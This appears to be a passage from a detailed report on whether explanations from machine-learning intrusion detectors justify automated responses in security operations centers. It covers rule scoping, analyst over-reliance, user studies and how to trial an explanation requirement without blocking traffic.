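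The evidence for an attack (premise 3) was no better than before, but the action now fitted its target (premise 4). A SOC that can't improve its detector may still be able to make its automated responses much less damaging.

The zero figure covers only harmless traffic, though. In the earlier test, the passive strategy let about a quarter of malicious traffic through, so someone has to decide whether saving the UDP traffic is worth the extra risk.

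In the other two rows, retraining the detector greatly reduced the number of false positives, but xNIDS still blocked about 96% of those that remained. A narrower rule protects harmless traffic next to an attack, but not harmless traffic that the detector mistakes for an attack. If the workstation's transfer is really a backup, dropping only that flow keeps the user's email working but still stops the backup.

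### Whether the rules needed the explanation

Wei and colleagues conclude that the experiment "proves that it is costly and dangerous" to respond directly to detection results. Their evidence is a comparison with FIRMA, an older system that derives signatures from malware and blocks whole machines. FIRMA performed about as well as xNIDS under the aggressive strategy, which was the worst of the three strategies for benign traffic. But xNIDS had the explanation under that strategy too. Both systems blocked too much because they blocked whole machines, so the comparison shows the value of a narrow scope but provides little evidence about the value of an explanation.

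The scope depends mostly on the packet counts. The feature weights determine only whether the scope is a flow or a machine, and the important features supply values for the rule. The explanation may also affect the scope indirectly, because step 1 seems to determine which packets xNIDS counts. The counting is crude. Suppose an attacker's machine sends 12 TCP packets and step 1 fails to remove one TCP packet from a colleague's laptop. The highest count for an address is 12 and the highest for a protocol is 13, so xNIDS would treat this as an attack from several machines and might also block the laptop's connection.

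Wei and colleagues would have had to run the rule generator without the explanation to find out what it contributed. They could have kept the same detector, whitelist and strategy, and filled in each rule from the addresses and protocol of the flagged packet. They report no such test in the paper or its appendices. A fixed policy of blocking only the flagged kind of flow might therefore have protected the 136,425 harmless samples just as well.

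*Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a more recent study, separates these effects better by distinguishing detection alone, detection with an explanation that nobody acts on, and detection with an explanation that leads to a change. It attributes any fall in false positives to the change, not to the explanation itself. However, the changes are to alert thresholds and how alerts are sorted, so someone would still have to apply the design to the scope of a block.

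A security system can limit its response without explaining its verdict. Microsoft offers granular containment for critical assets so that essential infrastructure keeps running during an attack. According to trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, this feature blocks particular ports and directions of traffic depending on the machine's role. A domain controller, the server that handles logins on a Windows network, would get a milder response than a laptop, whatever the reasons for the verdict. Administrators can also exempt individual accounts, devices and addresses altogether, much like the whitelist in xNIDS, though Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it.

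Software can also derive precise rules from the traffic itself. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) uses a language model to write Suricata rules from recorded traffic. Its rules had a false positive rate of 0.0072% on benign traffic, and it wrote no malware rules for any of 191 harmless recordings. These figures aren't comparable with those for xNIDS, because the data and task differ, but they show that a precise rule doesn't have to start from a detector's explanation.

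*IDSForge* (2026) takes the opposite approach, using the same rules to detect unusual traffic and explain it. It trains a neural network to describe the boundaries of benign traffic and converts the result into rules that Suricata can run. The explanation doesn't have to be translated into a rule, so nothing is lost between them, and an operator can delete a bad rule without retraining the network. But because the rules describe normal traffic, a violation shows the SOC only how a flow is unusual, not whether the machine behind it is infected.

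*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents EXP-SEC, a method for improving the explanation. EXP-SEC first isolates the packets or flow that probably caused the alert. Its explanations allow a feature to belong to several groups, whereas xNIDS puts each feature in only one. EXP-SEC then translates the result into terms that analysts use. It beats xNIDS on measures designed for groups and overlaps, and does about as well on descriptive accuracy, sparsity and stability.

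All of these measures assess the quality of the explanation. Kumar and Thing designed EXP-SEC for analysts, so its scores don't show that a firewall rule based on it would let more harmless traffic through. Its ability to isolate the suspect packets is probably the most useful part for writing such a rule, because blocking depends more on having the right address than on a better ranking of features.

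### The least intrusive response that works

Huang, Robin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response*, start from the attack rather than the model's features. In their view, methods like SHAP fall short because a list of important features doesn't explain why a system took a particular action. They want a minimal response, which they define as the least intrusive countermeasure that is still effective.

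They use D3FEND, a catalogue of defences from the research organisation MITRE. It connects attacks to defences through the things that both act on, such as files, programs and network traffic. An attack needs every item on its list of required things, so interfering with any one of them may be enough to stop it. Their method has five steps:

1. Match the alert to a known attack technique.
2. List the things that the attack uses, and fill in their details from the alert.
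3. Look up defences that act on those things in a suitable way. Restoring a connection that the attacker created, for example, makes no sense.
4. Leave out any defence for which the alert lacks the necessary details, such as an IP address.
5. Let a planning program choose among the rest by weighing the reduction in risk against the disruption.

Step 4 is a useful discipline. However confident the detector is, the software can't consider blocking an address that nobody has identified.

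The catalogue doesn't show which response is the least intrusive, though. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who tampers with the login system of a Unix machine. Any of four defences could be enough: filtering the requests that programs make to the operating system, stopping a program, deleting a file, or rebooting the machine. They suggest that experts would probably prefer them in that order. D3FEND puts stopping a program and rebooting in the same class because they have the same purpose, even though rebooting interrupts everything on the machine rather than a single program. Choosing between them requires knowing what else the machine is doing.

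A narrow response can also be useless. In another of their examples, a scheduled job on a Linux server keeps running a malicious script, which contacts a domain whose IP address changes. Blocking the current address would disrupt almost nobody else, but it would stop working against the attacker once the address changed. Huang and colleagues would first block the connection to the attacker's server and then remove the malicious files. The software monitors these responses to make sure they stay in force, and each expires after a set time to live unless the software renews it.

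The researchers ran both defences on an infected part of a test system, but they didn't evaluate how well the whole method performs. So there is no evidence yet that the method would choose less disruptive responses than xNIDS or a fixed policy would.

### Matching the action to what the explanation identifies

To justify an automated action in a SOC, an explanation must name the responsible flow, machine or account in enough detail for software to act on it. It must also support the narrowest action that would stop the attack.

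Both parts of this condition can fail even when the explanation sounds competent. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security experts reviewed detection rules written by a language model, and one of them found a rule with the wrong port and the wrong direction of traffic. If that rule had been used to block traffic, it would have cut off something unrelated and let the attack continue. A rule can also be too narrow. For example, dropping only requests to open new TCP connections won't stop data theft over a connection that is already open.

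When a detector scores one flow at a time, the addresses in the alert are enough to identify the flow. But when a detector scores a long stream of traffic from many machines, the last packet before the alert may come from an uninvolved machine. The SOC then needs to know which machine's traffic raised the score, and finding that out is the most valuable thing a method like xNIDS could do.

The workstation alert lists a large volume, a new destination and the hour. Even if the SOC has good evidence of theft, these facts support the three possible actions to very different degrees.

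| Action | What the explanation would have to identify | Whether it does | Whether the action would stop the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the flow | The workstation and the destination | Yes | Yes, unless the thief switches to another destination |
| Isolate the machine | A sign that the machine itself is compromised, such as a malicious program | No | Yes, for as long as the isolation lasts |
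| Disable the account | A sign that somebody is misusing the account, such as a login from another country | No | Only if the transfer depends on the account |

The explanation therefore supports dropping the flow but no stronger action. The rule should cover this workstation and destination, because a rule for the port alone could stop unrelated transfers. It should expire at, say, 09:00, when an analyst can look at the case. If the transfer turns out to be a backup, the company will have lost only one night's copy.

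The strongest argument for isolating the machine anyway is that, as Hammar points out, attackers may change their strategy to get around a defence. Suppose the thief sends 100 megabytes a minute and the software needs two minutes to recognise each new destination. Every switch then lets the thief take another 200 megabytes, which could be the company's entire customer database.

A SOC can deal with much of this by expanding the response as evidence accumulates. Suppose the workstation starts another large transfer to a second unknown server ten minutes after the first block. This suggests that something on the machine is trying to get data out, and that blocking one connection is probably not enough. A backup program that switches to a spare server would look similar, but a quick check of the backup settings would help tell them apart. If the settings show no spare server, isolating the workstation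 becomes the narrowest action likely to work.

Some attacks don't leave time to try a milder response first. In the ransomware example, doing so could have meant losing thousands of files. The neural network gave no explanation, but the file activity showed which machine was affected, and isolating it was already the narrowest response sure to stop the damage in time.

Nothing in the workstation alert supports action against the account, and containing the user wouldn't stop the data transfer. According to jeffreyappel.nl, an independent blog, containment makes protected machines block incoming traffic from that user over certain protocols that attackers often use. This could keep a thief with a stolen password from moving to other machines, but the workstation is sending its data out to the internet.

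## Whether explanations help analysts decide when to act

In Darktrace's survey, 70% of security professionals said that the AI in their SOC acts only with human approval. In such a SOC, an analyst would see the score of 0.97 and the explanation before approving or rejecting the software's proposal to isolate the workstation. The explanation may help the analyst tell right verdicts from wrong ones, or it may just make the analyst more willing to approve. The analyst will probably feel more confident either way, but being more willing to approve does not help the owner of a harmless machine.

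### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting the software's verdict when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Each has a simple rate:

over-reliance = wrong verdicts accepted / all wrong verdicts

under-reliance = right verdicts rejected / all right verdicts

To measure these rates, an experimenter needs alerts whose true cause is known, including a good number that the software got wrong. For comparison, analysts also have to judge some alerts without the explanation and, ideally, some with a dummy explanation, since random highlights helped people almost as much as LIME's did in the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

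The invented results below show why the wrong verdicts matter so much.

| Explanation | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Analyst's accuracy if 10% of verdicts are wrong | Analyst's accuracy if 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 69% | 65% |
| Persuasive | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Helpful | 95% | 15% | 94% | 90% |

The persuasive explanation doubles over-reliance, from 40% to 80%. But if the software is right about 90% of the test alerts, the analysts' accuracy still rises from 69% to 87.5%, so the experimenter may conclude that the explanation works. The harm shows up in the accuracy figure only when the software is wrong about more of the alerts.

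An analyst's approval is evidence that a verdict is right, and its likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. With the helpful explanation, the analyst is 0.95 / 0.15, or about 6.3, times as likely to approve a right verdict as a wrong one. The ratio is 1.75 when the analyst sees only the score, and 1.2 with the persuasive explanation. The persuasive explanation therefore makes approval weaker evidence than it would be with no explanation.

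### What practitioners say they want

Practitioners mostly like the idea of explanations. In *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who use, manage or build security classification tools, and asked them about four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, the model's confidence, similar past examples, and the earlier history of the file or address. Between 14 and 16 of them thought each kind would be helpful.

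The interviewees were less happy with machine learning as a guide to action. One manager compared it to a car's check-engine light, which shows that something is wrong but leaves the driver to find out what it is and what to do about it. The same manager had seen analysts struggle with readable rules too, and look for whoever wrote a signature to ask what it meant. Ten interviewees wanted explanations so they could check the model, and nine so they could understand the attack. Nobody said the confidence figure helped them understand the attack.

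Six of the 18 interviewees said that machine learning shouldn't be used alone, and one of them wanted "a human to be the final button pusher". But a security engineer worried that a wrong explanation could convince an analyst that a real attack was a false positive. Interviewees disagreed about whether an explanation should recommend a response. The manager who made the check-engine comparison wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, but also considered such advice risky. Another manager thought it might conflict with the SOC's approved playbooks.

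Only two of the 18 interviewees were security analysts, while seven were managers. The interviewees were reacting to descriptions of explanations, so the interviews show what practitioners expect to find useful, which may differ from what would improve their decisions.

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC practitioners and interviewed 24 analysts from all three tiers. Participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate outputs when the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One analyst said that extra information with 60% accuracy could still save time, because analysts would learn from experience when it was wrong. Rastogi and colleagues treat this willingness as a reason to build better explanations, but it also looks a lot like over-reliance.

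The analysts in these interviews wanted less detail than many tools provide. During triage, one ignored long explanations and looked for the next step. Rastogi and colleagues drew a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls with too much. They built it by rating what people said about trust and didn't check anyone's decisions, so the amount of explanation that produced the most trust could simply be the most persuasive.

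The proposed system, CORTEX, adjusts the explanation to the analyst's tier. In one example, a first-tier analyst gets a sentence about traffic to a known malicious address and advice to quarantine the machine. The timeline of related events appears only if the analyst passes the case to a higher tier. This suits a hurried analyst, but the person who may quarantine the machine sees the least evidence.

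The CORTEX paper also reports a pilot in which analysts handled ten alerts with either basic explanations or CORTEX's. With CORTEX, the average time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64%. The paper gives no sample size for the pilot. Matching the model's confidence is also an odd goal, because full trust in a confident but wrong verdict would count as a success.

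### The work of reading explanations

Explanations also take time. Singh and Mulgund (2025) call this burden "explanation load" in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*. They interviewed twelve threat analysts, detection engineers and chief information security officers. With AI, these people have fewer raw events to sort through, but they have to read and verify confidence scores, highlighted features and records of where the evidence came from.

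*AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, a University at Buffalo School of Management article about Singh's research, gives the number of interviews as 32. The larger figure may come from a later stage of the project, but the article is a weak source for it because it says that AI wrote it and a staff member edited it. It also reports that practitioners' trust rises after visible successes and falls after errors. If so, an analyst's approval may depend more on the software's recent performance than on the explanation.

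According to the same article, practitioners ask whether a finding is convincing enough to act on, and whether they could later defend the decision to regulators, lawyers or auditors. These questions are not quite the same as whether the finding is true. Some organisations require formal documentation from anyone who overrides the AI. If analysts must write a reason to reject an isolation but can approve it with a click, a tired analyst has a motive to approve it that is unrelated to the evidence.

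### What analysts did in a working SOC

The best evidence on what analysts do with explanations comes from a failed deployment described in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, a 2022 study from Sandia National Laboratories. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues added an explanation tool to the software of a team of 11 analysts. A model classified PDF files and macros as malicious or benign. For each verdict, the tool used TreeSHAP to rank the ten most influential features, with red bars for those that suggested malware and green bars for those that suggested a harmless file.

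The researchers logged clicks and cursor movements for 36 days before introducing the tool and 43 days after. Over both periods, the model triggered 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to events, which get a deeper investigation. Before the change, only an older explanation was available, and analysts opened it in two of nine events. With the new tool, they opened the explanation in two of eight.

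Some of this was bad luck or bad design. The tool sat in a collapsible menu in a separate program, and not everyone could attend the one-day training. But the researchers also concluded that they had been wrong to assume that checking how a detector reached its result was part of these analysts' work. The analysts had other information that was easier to use, including the suspicious file itself. Their preference seems sensible, since anyone who can examine the PDF has little need for a chart explaining a model's classification of it.

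Nyre-Yu and colleagues say that the tool didn't improve the accuracy of decisions, but they recorded only whether analysts agreed with the model, not who was right. Analysts agreed with it in 15 of the 16 events with a definite verdict, which could mean that the model was excellent or that the analysts relied on it too much. The table of events also leaves out the 2,817 alerts that nobody promoted, where any wrongly dismissed attacks would be. The researchers also tried to measure trust with a survey, but only one of the 11 analysts answered it.

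The explanations did interest the three people who maintained the model. Their work includes finding the model's mistakes and choosing new training examples, so they had a reason to ask why it had misjudged a file. They complained that the tool didn't show how confident the model was.

Analysts may have more use for an explanation when they don't understand a tool at all. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) watched six US Navy analysts use two tools during simulated attacks. The analysts lacked a clear idea of how the tools produced their scores, and some distrusted or misused the tools as a result. One tool scored how unusual the traffic was, so analysts had to work out for themselves when unusual traffic deserved investigation. They needed an explanation of what the score means. That explanation is the same for every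 alert, and a SOC can teach it in advance. The study didn't test whether such an explanation would have improved their decisions.

### Experiments with security alerts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation in a security copilot, an AI assistant that recommends how to handle alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. Two senior analysts checked the correct answers beforehand.

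| Style | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Judgements changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence display with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The difference between the best and worst styles is about 16 correct answers out of 96. This is encouraging, but the experiment can't show whether the difference came from better judgement or from persuasion. Nobody worked without an explanation, and Rajhans doesn't report separate results for the alerts that the copilot got right and wrong. If the copilot was usually right, a more persuasive style would have raised accuracy even without improving judgement.

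The other measures don't settle whether the explanations helped. The paper calls the changed judgements under the best explanation style "justified", but its definition counts every change, including those from a right answer to a wrong one. Its "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a high score may only mean that people trusted the copilot a lot. The one direct sign of over-reliance is that people read the written rationales quickly and sometimes accepted them uncritically, especially if they were novices. Rajhans, a manager at the security software company Palo Alto Networks, reasonably recommends larger studies in real SOCs before anyone generalises from 24 people.

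The other experiment does include wrong verdicts. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that learned from simulated analysts to select which information about an alert a person should look at. The assistant uses SHAP to show the evidence for and against each type of attack, and the person decides without a recommendation from it.

Twelve of the 13 participants had never used an intrusion detection system. Each participant classified four alerts with all the information, four with only ContextBuddy's selection, and four with a selection they could change. In every set of four, a model had correctly classified one attack and one harmless event, and had produced one false positive and one false negative.

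| Measure | All information | ContextBuddy's selection | Selection that people could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Accuracy on the false positive | 0% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Accuracy on the false negative | 84.6% | 92.3% | 61.5% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

With ContextBuddy's selection, the group got 45 of 52 answers right, compared with 34 when they saw everything. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers were on false positives, the alerts that would lead a SOC to isolate harmless machines. People also trusted the explanations less while making better decisions with them. The difference in trust is small, but it is a reason to be careful about judging an explanation by how much people trust it.

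This still isn't evidence that explanations help, because people had SHAP explanations in all three conditions. The conditions differed in how much information people had to read. The gain also disappeared when people could switch back to the full set, though fatigue or harder alerts may explain this, since that condition always came last and used the same four alerts. The participants were also novices with two or three minutes per alert, and an experienced analyst might know which features to ignore without help.

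### Explanations that people can check

Larger experiments outside security give a reason for caution. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were. People using the assistant did better than people alone or the assistant alone, but adding explanations didn't increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer whether it was right or wrong, as the persuasive explanation does in the invented table.

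Users scored 86.5% with ContextBuddy's selection, while ContextBuddy alone classified 75% of the alerts correctly. This is weak evidence of a gain, because the comparison involved only 13 people and 12 alerts.

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations so often disappoint because an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. An accurate description of the model's reasoning doesn't do this by itself. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation.

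In the workstation alert, "Volume contributed 0.53 to the score" may be entirely faithful, but an analyst has nothing on the network to compare it with. The analyst can, however, look up the destination's name in the backup schedule. Sandia's analysts could often make a similar check by examining the file, without any explanation.

Security is probably better suited to verification than many of the tasks in these experiments, because a SOC keeps logs and can call the person whose machine is behaving abnormally. But some alerts remain hard to verify. If an employee with legitimate access is slowly copying customer records, an analyst may need days to find out why, and a list of features won't shorten that much. Verification is also worthwhile only if it takes less time than investigating from scratch. Checking a written rationale with 20 citations could easily take as long, unless software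 has already checked most of them.

### What an approval step adds

An analyst who approves an action because the explanation reads well adds little protection. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 isolations and 100 of them are wrong. At the rates in the invented table, an analyst with persuasive explanations would stop 20 of the 100 wrong isolations and 45 of the 900 right ones. With helpful explanations, the analyst would stop 85 of the wrong ones and still stop 45 of the right ones. In both cases, all 1,000 isolations wait for a person, and an attacker can use that time.

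A weak approval can also mislead later readers of the case, because "Approved by an analyst" looks like independent confirmation even if the analyst only read the software's own account. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal described Uber's reviews as little more than symbolic, and that description would fit such an approval.

A 98% approval rate for proposed isolations could mean that the software is excellent or that analysts approve nearly everything. A SOC can find out which by planting harmless cases with wrong verdicts and convincing explanations in the queue, and making sure that approving them disconnects nothing. The share of these cases that analysts approve measures their over-reliance. Similarly, the share of planted attacks with correct verdicts that they reject measures their under-reliance. The SOC needs many cases of both kinds, because if analysts approve 10 of 20 planted false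 alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

Approval is worth the delay when the analyst adds something the software lacked. One manager in Mink and colleagues' study didn't know anyone who reacts to an alert without investigating first. If a SOC expects analysts to investigate before approving, its approval screen can include a field for what they found, such as "not in the backup schedule; user says she started no transfer". An analyst could make up the entry, but unlike a click alone, it gives colleagues something to check later.

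### Ways to reduce over-reliance

One remedy is to ask analysts for their own judgement before showing them the software's verdict, which is a form of what researchers call cognitive forcing. According to earlier work summarised by Singh and colleagues, delaying the AI's recommendation can reduce over-reliance but can also cause under-reliance, particularly among experienced analysts who already distrust AI. A SOC would at least learn what its analysts would have decided alone. The method makes sense for an alert that can wait ten minutes, but in the ransomware example the company would lose another 6,000 files for every minute the analyst spent thinking.

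Counterfactuals let the analyst test the verdict. In Rajhans's experiment, people could move sliders to see how the recommendation would change if, say, the source address weren't on a list of known threats. Accuracy was 13 percentage points higher than with the confidence display, and each alert took only about three seconds longer. But participants reported a workload more than 50% higher, which would matter to someone with 200 alerts to review. The sliders also test the model, not the network, so they can show that the verdict depends entirely on one dubious feature but not whether anyone is stealing data.

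Another approach is to show evidence against the verdict alongside the evidence for it. Rajhans recommends statements such as an 80% likelihood of a threat with no sign of earlier lateral movement. The idea is sensible, but neither security experiment measured its effect. Rajhans offers it as a guideline, and everyone in the ContextBuddy study saw evidence on both sides, so there was no comparison group without the opposing evidence.

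The source of the contrary evidence matters too. SHAP can list a familiar port that lowered the workstation's score, but not the scheduled backup. If a column headed "evidence against theft" lists only that port, an analyst may reasonably assume that someone looked for innocent explanations and found nothing better. The column must include the results of the searches that a written rationale should cite, and identify any that nobody has run.

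## Testing an explanation requirement before it controls actions

A SOC that can't spare an analyst for every proposed isolation could use software to check the explanations. Under an explanation requirement, an automated action runs only if its explanation passes stated checks, and all other actions wait for a person to review them. For the workstation, the software might remove the listed features to see whether the score falls, confirm that the explanation names one machine and one destination, and look for the destination in the backup schedule.

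An explanation requirement could delay the isolation of a machine that is losing data, or approve action on false alarms almost as often as on real attacks. A security operations center (SOC) can measure the delay and how often the requirement approves each before letting it control any actions.

### How probable an attack must be

Let p be the probability that a case is a real attack, given everything the SOC knows. C_wrong is the cost of acting on a harmless case, and C_saved is the net loss that the action prevents in a real attack. The average gain from acting is

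p × C_saved − (1 − p) × C_wrong

Acting beats not acting when this is above zero, which happens when

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_saved)

If isolating the workstation by mistake does 20 units of harm and isolating it during a theft prevents 80, in whatever unit the company chooses, the threshold is 20 / (20 + 80) = 0.2. The SOC should then isolate it even if nearly four in five such isolations turn out to be mistakes. For a server that runs a dozen virtual machines, a mistake might do 400 units of harm and a correct isolation might prevent 100, so the threshold would be 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. The same alert could justify isolating the workstation but not the server.

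C_saved is the difference in damage between acting now and whatever would happen otherwise. It is easy to overestimate by counting all the damage from a theft. If an analyst would have looked at the alert in five minutes, the automated action saves only the data that would have been stolen in those five minutes.

The formula also leaves out the option of checking something first. At p = 0.3, isolating the workstation immediately gains 0.3 × 80 − 0.7 × 20 = 10 on average. Checking the backup schedule takes a minute, and that delay might reduce the saving in a real theft from 80 to 75. If the schedule reliably identified the harmless cases, checking first would gain 0.3 × 75 = 22.5 on average.

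In *Gather or Act?*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani (2026) studied the choice between checking first and acting immediately in a simulated chemical plant, using component faults instead of attacks. A group of sensor readings freezes because either a network link or a hardware module has failed. Tracing the link takes two minutes and shows which one failed, but the plant drifts toward a shutdown in the meantime. Judged with the true cause known, checking first was the best choice in only about 1% of all decisions. Judged by what the operator knew at the time, it was best in 15.5% of ambiguous decisions. In a harder set where the plant had no backup channel, it was best in 33.1% of ambiguous decisions.

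A SOC will make the same mistake if it judges its checks one case at a time, with hindsight. Looking in the backup schedule wastes a minute in every real theft and helps only in the harmless cases that look just like thefts.

### What the requirement has to add

Attacks are so rare that, even with an excellent detector, the share of alerts that are real can fall far below these thresholds. Stefan Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy is the classic source on this problem in intrusion detection. If a detector examines 100,000 events that include 10 attacks, catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, it produces about 10 true alerts and 100 false ones. Only 9% of the alerts are real, which is below even the workstation's threshold of 0.2.

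An explanation requirement is a second test applied to those 110 alerts. The table shows how its effect depends on the share of true alerts and the share of false alerts that pass.

| True alerts that pass | False alerts that pass | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no requirement) | All | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 8.9 | 90 | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |
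| 90% | 2% | 8.9 | 2 | 82% |
| 50% | 1% | 5.0 | 1 | 83% |

The ratio of the two pass rates, which is the likelihood ratio of a pass, determines the last column. Before the requirement is applied, the odds that an alert is a real attack are about 1 to 10. Raising the probability to 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, takes a ratio of about 40. Raising it to 0.2 takes a ratio of only 2.5. A requirement that passes 90% of true alerts and 10% of false ones has a ratio of 9, so it would justify isolating the workstation but not the server.

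A fall in wrong actions doesn't by itself show that a requirement works. When 90% of both kinds of alert pass, there are 10 fewer wrong actions, even though passing doesn't help distinguish real alerts from false ones. A rule that passed one alert in ten at random would cut wrong actions by 90%. The ratio isn't enough either, because in the last row half of the detected attacks wait for a person.

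Checks on the explanation alone will probably struggle to reach a ratio of 40, because the explanation for a harmless backup can be as faithful and stable as the one for a theft. Checking the backup schedule could work much better. If scheduled backups caused 95% of the false alerts and no real theft matched the schedule, this check alone would have a ratio of 20.

### A trial in which nothing gets blocked

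A SOC could test the requirement in six steps:

1. Write down the checks, their pass marks, and the action that would follow, before looking at any trial case.
2. Run the checks on past cases and then on live ones, recording what the software would have done but taking no action.
3. Add known false positives, and data unlike the data used to set the pass marks.
4. Ask investigators to decide which cases were attacks, without telling them which ones passed.
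5. Run a plain confidence threshold on the same cases, set so that it lets the same number through.
6. Report wrong actions, missed attacks and delay for both rules.

The checks in step 1 have to be specific enough for two people to apply them the same way. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) lists requirements that a SOC could start from. An AI agent that contains an attack must weigh data security against availability and business continuity, cite concrete evidence such as log records, and predict what would happen if it did nothing. Software can check that a log record exists, but whether the agent weighed those priorities properly is a matter of opinion. The SOC would have to decide in advance who judges that, and by what standard.

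Choosing the checks before testing also guards against lucky results. If a SOC tries 20 useless versions of a requirement, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. To reduce this risk, Mohammadi Ruzbahani named the main comparison in advance, evaluated the sealed test data only once, and adjusted the significance tests for all 20 planned comparisons. Most product evaluations are less rigorous, and a SOC could copy these precautions with little effort.

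Running the checks without letting them trigger actions makes it easier to establish whether an alert was a real attack, since an automatic isolation might stop a theft early and leave investigators unsure whether one had begun. Analysts still respond to live attacks as usual. Investigators also need to examine a random sample of the alerts that failed the checks. Otherwise nobody will find the attacks among them, and the requirement will seem to have missed none.

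The known false positives should include troublesome cases such as the off-site backup, the company-wide move to a new service, and the IT department's own vulnerability scan. Unfamiliar data could come from a later month, another office, or a type of attack that nobody used to set the pass marks. The SOC should report results for each group separately, because a good average can hide a failure in one of them.

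The invented results below, for 99 true and 1,000 false alerts, show why step 5 matters. The last column uses the workstation's costs of 20 and 80 and ignores any loss from delay.

| Rule | Wrong actions | Detected attacks left for a person | Added delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every alert | 1,000 | 0 | None | −12,080 |
| Explanation requirement | 100 | 10 | 15 seconds | 5,120 |
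| Confidence threshold | 96 | 6 | None | 5,520 |

The requirement cut wrong actions by 90%, but the confidence threshold did slightly better on every measure while letting through the same number of alerts (189) and computing no explanations. A SOC that compared only the first two rows would miss this. Investigators short of time can start with the alerts that only one rule passed, since the two rules differ only on those.

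If the requirement includes checking the backup schedule, the SOC should also test a confidence threshold combined with the same check. Otherwise, it may attribute the effect of the schedule check to the explanation.

A trial should time the explanation separately from the interval between detection and enforcement, as *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) recommends. The paper also proposes that software act without waiting for an explanation. The software would immediately take a cautious, reversible action, such as limiting how fast a camera can send data, and compute the explanation in parallel. The explanation would then help someone confirm, narrow, extend or undo the action. The paper doesn't claim to have implemented SHAP or LIME for this proposal. Acting first seems better for attacks that do their damage in seconds,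 and a trial could easily include it as another rule.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the SOC wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the actions its requirement allows are wrong. It needs about 300 independent cases that pass the requirement, with no errors among them. The calculation is the same as for checking an explanation with random draws. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. If one of the cases turns out to be an error, the SOC needs 473 cases in total.

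A target error rate of 1% only makes sense for an action with a threshold of 0.99, where a mistake does 99 times as much harm as a correct action prevents. The server's threshold of 0.8 allows a 20% error rate, which 14 cases without an error would be enough to support (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). A SOC should therefore work out these harms before deciding how long the trial has to be.

All of these figures assume that the cases are independent, and security alerts rarely are. If all 300 passed cases came from one ransomware outbreak on 300 machines, the requirement has handled one attack correctly, not 300. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases that the data is worth is

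n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of alerts per incident and ρ is the correlation between errors within an incident, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). With 30 incidents of 10 alerts each and ρ = 0.5, the 300 cases are worth about 55, and the SOC can only be confident that the error rate is below about 5%. With ρ = 1 they are worth 30, and the bound rises to nearly 10%.

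A SOC that has seen no errors cannot estimate ρ from its data. The safe course is to count incidents instead of alerts. The 1% target then requires 300 separate incidents. Few SOCs will have recorded that many real attacks, so they would also need simulated ones, which may be easier to recognise.

A better way to compare two rules is to repeatedly redraw whole incidents at random and see how much the results vary. Mohammadi Ruzbahani's analysis does this with 9,908 decisions from only 1,990 incidents. Redrawing whole incidents keeps related decisions together. It doesn't help with the 1% bound, because redrawing from cases without errors always gives zero errors.

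As with any detector's record, the count starts again after a retraining or a new set of definitions.

### Rules that need no explanation

The confidence threshold in step 5 is already common. *A Multi-Layer Cloud-IDS Pipeline with LLM and Adaptive Q-Learning Calibration* (2026) describes a system that accepts its model's verdict if the confidence exceeds 0.81 for network traffic, 0.66 for individual machines, or 0.87 for the software that runs virtual machines. The system compares less certain events with stored cases and, if that fails, sends them to a language model. Analysts get a separate list of results that still have low confidence.

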